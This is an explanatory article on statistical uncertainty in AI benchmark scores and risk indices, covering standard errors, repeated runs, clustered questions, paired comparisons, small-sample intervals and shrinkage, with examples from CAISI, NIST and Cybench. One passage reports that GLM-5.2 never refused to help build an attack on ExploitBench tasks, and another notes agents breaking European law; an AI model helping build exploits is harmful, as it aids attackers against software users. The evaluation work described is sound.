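# Statistical Uncertainty in AI Capability Benchmarks, and When to Exclude a Noisy Task from a Risk Index

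## What does a benchmark score estimate, and what is a risk index?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and government institutes use benchmarks to measure what models can do in areas such as mathematics, programming and biology, and to compare models with each other. No single benchmark covers everything of interest, so several organisations also combine benchmark scores into an index, which is a single figure for a model's overall capability or for the danger it poses.

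Every benchmark score is an estimate, because a benchmark holds only some of the questions its makers could have written, models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and graders and answer keys contain mistakes. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for comparing models, describes a test result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". Its re-analysis of one public leaderboard found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance.

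Errors in the scores that make up an index carry over into the index, so its builders have to decide what to do with a task whose scores are unreliable. They can keep it, give it less weight, report it separately, measure it again or leave it out. The choice may also depend on the purpose of the index, since leaving out a noisy test of algebra matters little compared with leaving out a noisy test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

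### From answers to an index

A question, in the sense used throughout, is the smallest unit that receives a score. It can be a multiple-choice item or a programming job that takes hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an idea of the range. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's centre for testing AI models and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Some of the benchmarks that CAISI ran on it look like this:

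| Benchmark | One question | What the score records |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | A graduate-level multiple-choice problem in biology, chemistry or physics | Share of questions answered correctly |
| FrontierScience (Olympiad track) | A science problem with a short written answer | Share of answers that a grading model marks as correct |
| SWE-Bench Verified | A reported fault in a real software project, for the model to repair | Share of the relevant test cases that the repaired code passes |
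| CTF-Archive | A security puzzle from a hacking competition | Share of puzzles solved |
| ExploitBench | A known vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | Share of the available "flags" captured, each flag marking a step towards a working attack |

Computing an index from a model's answers is mostly averaging. Suppose a benchmark has three questions, and a tester asks a model each one four times. The model gets one question right every time, another three times out of four, and the last one never. The question scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the benchmark score is their mean, 58%. If the same model scores 80% on a second benchmark, an index that averages the two equally is 69%. Each benchmark, or separately scored part of one, that enters an index is a component.

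Testers often collect only one answer per question. Suppose a model always gets one of a benchmark's three questions right, always gets another wrong, and sometimes gets the third right. With one answer per question, it scores either 67% or 33% depending on luck, even though the model hasn't changed. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) formalises this by giving each question a hidden probability that the model will answer it correctly. A single answer is a poor estimate of that probability, and collecting more answers improves the estimate.

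Some indices are more complex than an average of scores. For its index of overall capability, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school exam scoring. CAISI estimates one ability level for each AI model and one difficulty level for each question, choosing the levels that best predict which models solved which questions. It fitted the index to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the resulting scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

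### The fixed questions or the wider population

In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% on GPQA Diamond and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%. Each score could estimate either of two quantities, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact questions in the benchmark, meaning its average over many repeated runs. Generalized accuracy is the model's expected score over the wider population of similar questions.

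Either can be the right target. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond partly to check its own set-up against Z.ai's published score for GLM-5.2. For that purpose, only the fixed questions matter, because both parties used the same ones. But a claim that one model knows more science than another is about generalized accuracy, as are most claims people base on benchmarks. The 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, for example, already have fixes, so the concern is whether a model can exploit others.

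Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the wider population as an infinite, unseen "super-population" and bases the statistics on the assumption that the questions were drawn from it at random. Real benchmark makers do not draw questions at random. GPQA Diamond, for example, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. It could represent only the questions that would pass the same filter, a narrower set than "graduate-level science" and much narrower than the work of a scientist. Generalized accuracy extends beyond the fixed list of questions, but how far depends on what counts as "similar".

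The choice of target can change how two models compare. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 4.1 points on the fixed questions. If both models gave identical answers on every run, there would be no uncertainty about that lead on GPQA Diamond, but it could still shrink or reverse on a fresh set of equally hard questions. NIST's *New Report*, its summary of AI 800-3, uses data from the same benchmark to make the general point that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Whether GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 are such a pair depends on the size of the errors.

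### Sampling error, measurement error and bias

Sampling error arises because a benchmark includes only some of the questions it could have included. The 22 models that NIST tested scored particularly low on the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond. If the benchmark had included a few more chemistry questions and a few fewer physics questions, every one of those models would probably have scored somewhat lower, with no change in its capabilities. Sampling error affects only generalized accuracy, because measuring accuracy on a fixed set of questions doesn't involve sampling from a larger set.

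Measurement error is error in the recorded score on the questions the tester asked. In the three-question benchmark above, the model's answers varied, so the score came out at 67% or 33% when the right figure was 58%. A wrong answer key, a grader that misreads an answer, or a test machine that crashes halfway through a task also causes measurement error. Measurement error affects estimates of both targets.

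Testers can observe some of this noise directly by asking the model the same question again and seeing how much its answers vary, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. They have to infer the size of the sampling error from how much scores differ between the benchmark's questions, because they can't test the model on questions that nobody wrote.

The mix of the two errors can differ between similar tests. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies" the model judges whether a logical argument is valid. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both. A model tended to get a given penguin question right every time or wrong every time, while results varied more from one question to another. On the fallacies, results varied more between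 repeated runs of the same question and less between questions. A tester with money for more runs would therefore do better to repeat the fallacy questions and write new penguin questions.

Bias is error that pushes scores in one direction and does not average out. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who did not know about the prompt would have got a lower score whether they used 50 problems or 5,000. The scaffold, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, can also bias scores. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suspects that differences in instructions, scaffold and computing budget are the cause. Bias can raise scores too, as when a model's training data included the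 benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares such a model to a student who received the examination paper in advance.

Measurement error and bias overlap. Random grading mistakes add noise, while consistently marking down long answers adds bias, but both are errors in measurement. In practice, it matters whether more data would remove the error. It also matters what the tester set out to measure. If the target is a model's performance with the developer's own prompt, a score obtained without that prompt is inaccurate.

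### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error measures random error as the typical distance between an estimate and its target over repeated measurements. For the GPQA Diamond scores, CAISI reports standard errors of 1.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 points for GLM-5.2. Roughly, this means that if GLM-5.2 were tested on many sets of questions like GPQA Diamond, its scores would typically be about two points from its generalized accuracy.

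A confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated from the standard error. If the measurement were repeated many times, a chosen share of these intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. For most benchmarks of reasonable size, the 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, which gives about 92.6% to 98.4% for GPT-5.5 and 87.5% to 95.3% for GLM-5.2.

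GPT-5.5's 4.1-point lead on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.5 points if we treat the two scores as independent measurements. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 9.0, which includes zero, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 would also do better on similar questions is suggestive but short of the usual standard. This estimate is cautious because it ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question gives a narrower interval whenever they tend to get the same questions wrong, and here that interval might exclude zero.

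The sign "±" has no fixed meaning. It can mark a standard error or a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as wide for the same amount of noise. CAISI has reported both kinds of margin for Chinese models. The error bars in its charts of GLM-5.2's benchmark scores are standard errors, while the ± beside DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability index is a 95% confidence interval. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the precision by a factor of about two.

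More seriously, the interval covers only the errors included in its calculation, which normally exclude bias. GLM-5.2 has standard errors between 0.8 and 1.4 points on the three mathematics benchmarks, but the prompt alone shifted scores by several times that much.

### Capability indices and risk indices

A capability index summarises how well a model performs tasks, while a risk index is meant to summarise how dangerous the model is, which depends only partly on capability. A model that can answer advanced virology questions but reliably refuses to help with weapons may pose less risk than a weaker model that helps anyone who asks. Risk indices may therefore also include tests of safeguards, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, and of harmful behaviour, such as deception. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of benchmark by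 purpose, saying that traditional benchmarks reward proficiency at a task and safety benchmarks are about reducing risk.

Existing indices combine these components in different ways. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behaviour and appears beside separate capability indices. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI, a safety organisation that runs a monitoring platform in China, launched its Risk Indices alongside a Capability Score and a Safety Score.

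GLM-5.2 shows why capability and safeguards are awkward to combine in one index. It captured 21.4% of the available flags on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ten tasks from the same benchmark, it never refused to help build an attack. A capability index would use only the 21.4%, but a risk index that also counts safeguards has to include both results, and no statistical rule determines how much the modest capability should offset the lack of refusals. CAISI avoids the problem by reporting capability and safeguards separately.

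CAISI also tests capabilities and safeguards under different conditions. It ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It ran the safeguard tests on the publicly available versions of GPT-5.5 and the Opus models. An index that averaged the two sets of results would therefore not describe any system in use.

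A risk index is also not a probability of harm. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the judgement of the safety report, written by more than 100 experts, that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. A precise risk index could still be a poor guide to danger if its components test the wrong things.

### Two levels of exclusion

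"Dropping the noisy part" can mean removing a single question from a benchmark or a whole component from an index, and these decisions require different tests.

A benchmark question is sound if its answer key is right, its wording is clear, and stronger models answer it correctly more often than weaker ones. Reviewers can check this by reading the question and comparing many models' results on it. NIST estimated the difficulty of every question in GPQA Diamond and suggests that such estimates can help find problematic ones. A difficulty estimate alone cannot show that a question is flawed, because a question that nearly every model fails may have a wrong answer key or may be hard.

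A benchmark can be a poor component of a risk index even if every question in it is sound. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so its scores have considerable sampling error however good the problems are. A component should be judged by how much it adds to what the index is supposed to measure, given its noise, and by whether any other component measures the same thing.

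Removing one item can also change an index more than a benchmark. Removing one question from a benchmark of 200 changes the score by at most half a percentage point. Removing one component from an equally weighted index of six raises the weight of each remaining component from a sixth to a fifth. If the removed component was the only one on biology, the index no longer measures biological risk.

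## How far can a score be off because the benchmark has few questions?

On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that would solve half of all similar questions typically scores about five percentage points above or below 50% by chance. The typical error falls to 2.5 points with 400 questions and half a point with 10,000. The formulas behind these figures are decades old. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, brought them together for language models in November 2024.

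### The standard error of a score

Suppose the n questions in a benchmark are independent draws from the wider population of similar questions. Let V be the variance of a single question's score, meaning its average squared distance from the model's generalized accuracy. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total of all n scores has a variance of nV. The benchmark score is that total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves V/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

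standard error = √(V / n)

Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

If every answer is simply right or wrong, V depends only on the generalized accuracy, p. A right answer scores 1, which is 1 − p above the average, and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer scores 0, which is p below the average, and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), and the formula becomes:

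standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true accuracy p is unknown, so testers use the observed score instead. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, GLM-5.2's score of 91.4% gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's score of 95.5% gives 1.5. CAISI published the same standard errors.

The right-or-wrong formula overstates the uncertainty for benchmarks that give partial credit, because partial scores spread out less than ones and zeros with the same average. Miller found that Meta's technical report on Llama 3 made this mistake by applying the formula to every benchmark. The general formula, with V estimated from the scores, works for both kinds of benchmark.

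### Asking each question more than once

V is the sum of two variances, B and W. B, for "between questions", is the variance across questions of the model's average score on each question. W, for "within a question", is the variance of the model's scores on repeated runs of the same question, averaged over the questions.

If a tester asks each question K times and averages the results, the within-question part shrinks and the other part stays the same:

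standard error = √((B + W/K) / n)

Miller works through an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from varying answers. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that implies the following:

| Answers per question | Variance remaining | Standard error (points) |
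|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 44% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 3.2 |
| No limit | 33% | 2.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. New questions improve precision more than repeats do because they reduce both parts of the variance. In this example, 200 questions asked once give the same precision as 100 questions asked four times, with half as many answers to generate and grade. Repeats are still often easier, because a tester can rerun a model overnight but may need an expert to write each new question.

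Repeats help much more when the target is benchmark accuracy. The questions are then fixed, so B drops out of the formula and only W/K remains. Ten answers per question instead of one would cut the standard error in the example from 4.1 points to 1.3, and more repeats would bring it closer to zero.

A tester who asks each question more than once has to average the answers to each question first and then calculate the standard error across questions. In Miller's example, treating ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.2.

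There are two other ways to remove answer noise, and Miller recommends only one of them. On a multiple-choice test where the model answers without reasoning first, the tester can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score. This removes W completely, but it doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering, which now include most leading models.

The other method is to lower the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. At zero, the model always gives its likeliest answer. In a true-or-false version of the example, the model would always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same and repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can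 also add bias. If the chances of success are spread evenly from a third to 100%, the model's true accuracy is 67%, but at zero temperature it scores 75%.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent questions, and many benchmarks break that assumption. DROP and RACE-H, two reading comprehension tests, have several questions about each passage. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the second question about a passage adds less information than the first.

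The clustered standard error corrects for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the tester subtracts the overall average from each score and multiplies the two differences. The product is positive when the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. The tester then adds up the products, doubles the total, divides it by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance to get the corrected variance. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the variance barely changes. If the model always gets all or none of a group right, each group counts as a single question.

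Miller measured the effect using Anthropic's models. The last column below shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
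| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Correcting for grouped questions cuts DROP's effective number of questions by almost nine tenths and RACE-H's by less than a fifth. A tester therefore can't predict the size of the correction from the number of groups alone.

Grouping is a particular problem when benchmark makers use AI to multiply a small set of handwritten questions. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents break European law while carrying out ordinary requests. It expanded 60 handwritten requests to 600 by automatic rewording. For six of the seven models, the clustered confidence interval was about 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the naive one, so the 600 requests are worth roughly 65 to 100 independent ones. (For the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper prints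 the same interval twice.) On the naive intervals, Qwen3 8B looks clearly more law-abiding than Kimi K2 (49.5–55.9% against 42.8–48.1%), but the clustered intervals overlap heavily (44.5–60.8% and 37.4–53.4%).

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two scores are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. Two models that take the same benchmark rarely have independent scores, because they tend to find the same questions hard. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the gap stays roughly the same. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the gap on each question and then the standard error of those gaps. The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and r, the correlation between the models' question scores:

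standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of GPT-5.5's 4.1-point lead over GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond would fall from about 2.5 points to 1.8, and the 95% interval would run from 0.6 to 7.6. The interval would exclude zero at any correlation above about 0.3.

Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra testing, but it does require question-by-question results, and developers often publish only totals. *evalci* lacked question-by-question results for the nine models it re-analyzed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, so it had to use an unpaired test.

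Pairing also doesn't solve the problem of multiple comparisons in the MMLU ranking. Ranking nine models involves 36 possible comparisons, and if all nine were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce nearly two false positives on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, about 2.2 standard errors, which would normally be significant. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the lead narrowly missed the threshold, even with 14,042 questions.

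### How many questions are enough?

A tester can calculate in advance the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap between two models that a benchmark can reliably detect. By convention, a measured gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the models are equally good. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall below that threshold about half the time, and the test will miss the difference. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes the minimum detectable effect 2.80 standard errors.

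Turning this around gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of size δ:

n = 2.80² × (D + 2W/K) / δ²

D is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores. W is the answer noise from before, here assumed equal for both models, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question.

Miller sets D to 1/9 and W to zero, and finds that detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 questions. The paper therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

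Miller describes the example as having a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, but a D of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With a correlation of 0.5, D would be 1/12 and the benchmark would need 727 questions. More importantly, the calculation sets W to zero, which assumes that the tester has removed all answer noise. With one answer per question and the W of 1/6 from the earlier example, the requirement rises to nearly 3,900 questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is therefore big enough to detect a three-point gap only if the tester also repeats each question many times.

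Most benchmarks are a fixed size, so the practical question is what they can detect. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, moving from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The same assumptions give these figures for other sizes, rounded to whole points:

| Questions | 1 answer each | 10 answers each | No limit on answers |
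|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 198 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A test with 40 questions and one answer to each would usually detect a gap between two models only if it were about 30 points or more. Unlimited repeats of each question would lower that threshold only to 15 points. These figures depend on how difficulty varies and how closely the two models agree, so real benchmarks will differ, but a 40-question test won't reliably detect a five-point gap under any realistic assumptions.

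### Did the top Cybench score really rise?

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are about this small, because each task takes an expert a long time to build. One example is Cybench, a set of puzzles from professional hacking competitions. Concordia AI uses it to track the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and reported in late 2025 that the top score had risen from 25.0 to 40.0 in a year.

Whether chance could explain the rise depends on how many tasks Concordia AI used and how often it ran them, but its summary of findings gives neither number. *Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced the benchmark with 40 tasks, and the benchmark's website also lists 40, from four competitions. The scores fit a single run of the full set, since 10 out of 40 is 25.0% and 16 out of 40 is 40.0%. They would also fit 5 and 8 out of 20, or an average over several runs. A single run would not be unusual, since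 Princeton HAL, which maintains a public leaderboard for AI agents, ran each agent on Cybench only once or twice. The most natural reading is 40 tasks and one run, and the rest of the calculation assumes this in addition to i.i.d. results.

The standard error of the earlier score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or 6.8 points. For the later score it is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 40), or 7.7 points. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 10.3 points. The 15-point rise is 1.45 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and its 95% interval runs from −5 to 35 points.

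A paired comparison could change the conclusion. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error drops to 7.3 points, z rises to about 2.04, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 29.4 points. That correlation roughly corresponds to the newer model solving eight of the ten tasks the older one solved, plus eight others. The difference is then barely significant, and the formula is unreliable with so few tasks. An exact test of eight gains against two losses gives a p-value of 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05.

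Question-by-question results would show which correlation is right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists these results for eight models on all 40 tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into smaller steps, so the page also records partial credit, which would reduce the standard error further.

None of this is evidence that the top score stayed the same. If the true rise was 15 points, the unpaired test had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. Fifteen points is still the best single estimate, though picking the top score in each period biases it somewhat upward. The data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a doubling of the score or more. Later models removed any doubt that scores were rising. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every Cybench task.

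The calculation also assumes that the goal is to measure skill at hacking puzzles in general. Someone who only wants to know whether the newer model is better at these particular 40 tasks can ignore the variance between tasks, but would need repeated runs to estimate how much luck affected each score.

### Reading error bars

The rise between the two Cybench scores falls well short of significance in an unpaired test. A chart with error bars of one standard error would mislead many readers into thinking the rise is statistically significant, because the bars, which would run from 18.2 to 31.8 and from 32.3 to 47.7, don't overlap.

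Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, recommends in Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers plot 95% intervals and label them. Readers tend to treat a bar of one standard error on either side of a score as nearly certain to cover the true value, but the chance is only about 68%.

Overlapping 95% intervals can mislead in the opposite direction, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the models differ significantly. When the intervals just touch, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about 0.6%, far below the usual 5% limit. The paired test may find a difference even when the overlap is larger. The safest approach is to look at an interval for the gap itself. Miller recommends that developers publish one for each important comparison, along with the correlation between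 the two models' scores.

Many charts show error bars without defining them. Stats for Evals gives the example of Scale AI, which prints a "±" beside its scores without defining it. Anthropic has described some of its error bars as "bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. If that description is literal, the bars would capture only the variation in a model's answers to each problem and leave out the error from having few questions.

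The error bars on Princeton HAL's Cybench chart show the lowest and highest scores across runs. GPT-4o mini scored 7.5% on both of its runs, so the leaderboard lists its margin as plus or minus 0.00. But 7.5% is three tasks out of 40, so as an estimate of generalized accuracy it has a standard error of about four percentage points.

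## How should uncertainty be estimated when a benchmark has only tens of questions?

GPT-4o mini solved three of 40 tasks on Cybench, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of −0.7% to 15.7%, even though a solve rate can't be negative. If a model solves all 40, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, that would mean the model can certainly solve every similar task.

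This "normal interval" relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Scores don't follow a bell curve when there are only 40 questions and the true accuracy is near 0 or 100%. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed score, so the most extreme scores look the most precise. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will get all 40 questions right about 13% of the time, and the interval then has no width and excludes the true accuracy. Across all possible scores, the "95%" interval contains this model's true accuracy only 87% of the time.

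### Intervals for small samples

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes both problems by turning the calculation around. For each possible true accuracy, the tester works out the standard error that this accuracy would imply, and keeps the accuracy if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. After 40 passes out of 40, a true accuracy of 95% implies a standard error of 3.4 points. The score is then 1.45 standard errors away, so 95% stays in the interval. A true accuracy of 90% implies a standard error of 4.7 points, which puts the score 2.1 standard errors away, so 90% drops out. The cut-off is at 91.2%. With p̂ for the observed score and z = 1.96, the general formula is:

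Wilson interval = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²), or 40/43.84 for 40 questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that the centre of the interval is a weighted average of the observed score and 50%. The centre is the score the model would get if the tester added about four imaginary questions and counted half of them as right.

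Three other methods are common. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and excludes a true accuracy only if it would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. The Beta–Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, updates on s right and f wrong answers to get a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and takes the middle 95%. The bootstrap draws thousands of new sets of 40 results from the model's own results, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of their scores. If the model answered every question correctly, every new set scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

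| Method | 40 right out of 40 | 3 right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 to 100% | −0.7 to 15.7% |
| Bootstrap | 100 to 100% | 0 to 17.5% |
| Wilson | 91.2 to 100% | 2.6 to 19.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 91.2 to 100% | 1.6 to 20.4% |
| Beta–Bernoulli | 91.4 to 99.9% | 2.7 to 19.9% |

The same reasoning applies to scores near zero. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still extends to 8.8%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends them for agents with as few as three runs.

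### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total. They calculated each type of interval at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often it contained the true accuracy.

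Coverage of the normal and bootstrap intervals was well below the nominal level on the smaller benchmarks and came close to it only at 100 questions. The Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals had roughly nominal coverage at every size. The Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true accuracy more often than the nominal level.

Much of the normal interval's failure comes from tests where the model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the interval then has zero width and misses the true accuracy. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every number of right answers from 0 to n, and these two results make up 2/(n + 1) of all tests. That is half of tests with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100.

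The simulation favoured the Beta–Bernoulli method because both treated all accuracies as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Beta–Bernoulli intervals became too wide, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

Averaging over many accuracies can also hide failures at particular ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98% and recorded the worst result for each method as well as the average. All the intervals were meant to have 95% coverage:

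| Method | Coverage with 15 questions | Average over all sizes up to 100 | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69% | 83% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 83% | 17% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Beta–Bernoulli | 97% | 95% | 81% |

The Beta–Bernoulli method does worst when the true accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. With ten questions and a true accuracy of 2%, a single right answer raises the lower end of the interval to 2.3%, so the interval misses the true accuracy whenever the model gets any question right. Success rates that low are common in tests of dangerous capabilities, so Wilson or Clopper–Pearson is the safer default there. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. With 15 questions, the normal interval had 85% coverage and the Wilson interval had 96%.

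### Grouped questions and comparisons between models

All five methods assume that questions are independent. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks made up of 2 to 60 groups of five related questions. On the smaller benchmarks, even normal intervals with clustered standard errors were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size.

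They knew of no ready-made alternative outside Bayesian statistics, but Anglin has since tested one. It keeps the Wilson formula and replaces n with a smaller effective number of questions:

effective n = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)) × (1.96/t)²

B is the average number of questions per group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The value t comes from the t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one, and allows for the difficulty of estimating variation from only a few groups. Suppose a model scores 80% on 40 questions in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of questions is about 12, and the interval widens from 65–90% to 52–94%. In Anglin's simulations, with 5 to 50 groups, the adjusted intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

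In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, normal intervals for the gap between two models were also too narrow on small benchmarks, whether or not the models had answered the same questions. Bayesian intervals remained reliable. For models that answered the same questions, Arawjo prefers a simpler method that Bonett and Price published in 2012. Its worst-case coverage was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method, and it runs much faster.

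The Bonett–Price method adds two imaginary questions, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does, and then calculates a normal interval for the gap between the models' scores. In the earlier Cybench example, the newer model gained eight tasks and lost two. Without the added questions, the normal interval for its 15-point lead runs from 0.2 to 29.8 points and just excludes zero. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to 29.9 points and includes zero, which is consistent with the exact test's result that the lead could be due to chance.

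### Borrowing strength from other results

Testers usually have more data than one model's answers to one small benchmark, such as the same model's results on related benchmarks or other models' results on the same questions. The Wilson interval doesn't use this extra data and always adds its four imaginary questions at a score of 50%. Partial pooling also adds imaginary questions, but their number and score depend on the extra data.

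Suppose a model averages 60% across a family of related benchmarks, and its true accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. If those accuracies follow a beta distribution, the family average counts as (0.6 × 0.4)/0.1² − 1 = 23 extra questions, answered at 60%. The model then scores 90% on one more benchmark from the family. The pooled estimate depends on that benchmark's size:

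| Questions | Weight on the benchmark's own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 69% |
| 40 | 63% | 79% |
| 100 | 81% | 84% |
| 400 | 95% | 88% |

Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. Its strength depends on how much the benchmarks really differ. If the standard deviation between them were 20 points, the average would carry the weight of only 5 questions, and the estimate from 10 questions would be 80% instead of 69%.

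A logistic mixed model does the same for questions, benchmarks and models at once. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, because log-odds can take any value while probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. A simple version is:

log-odds that model m answers question i of benchmark b correctly = a(m) + c(m,b) − d(i)

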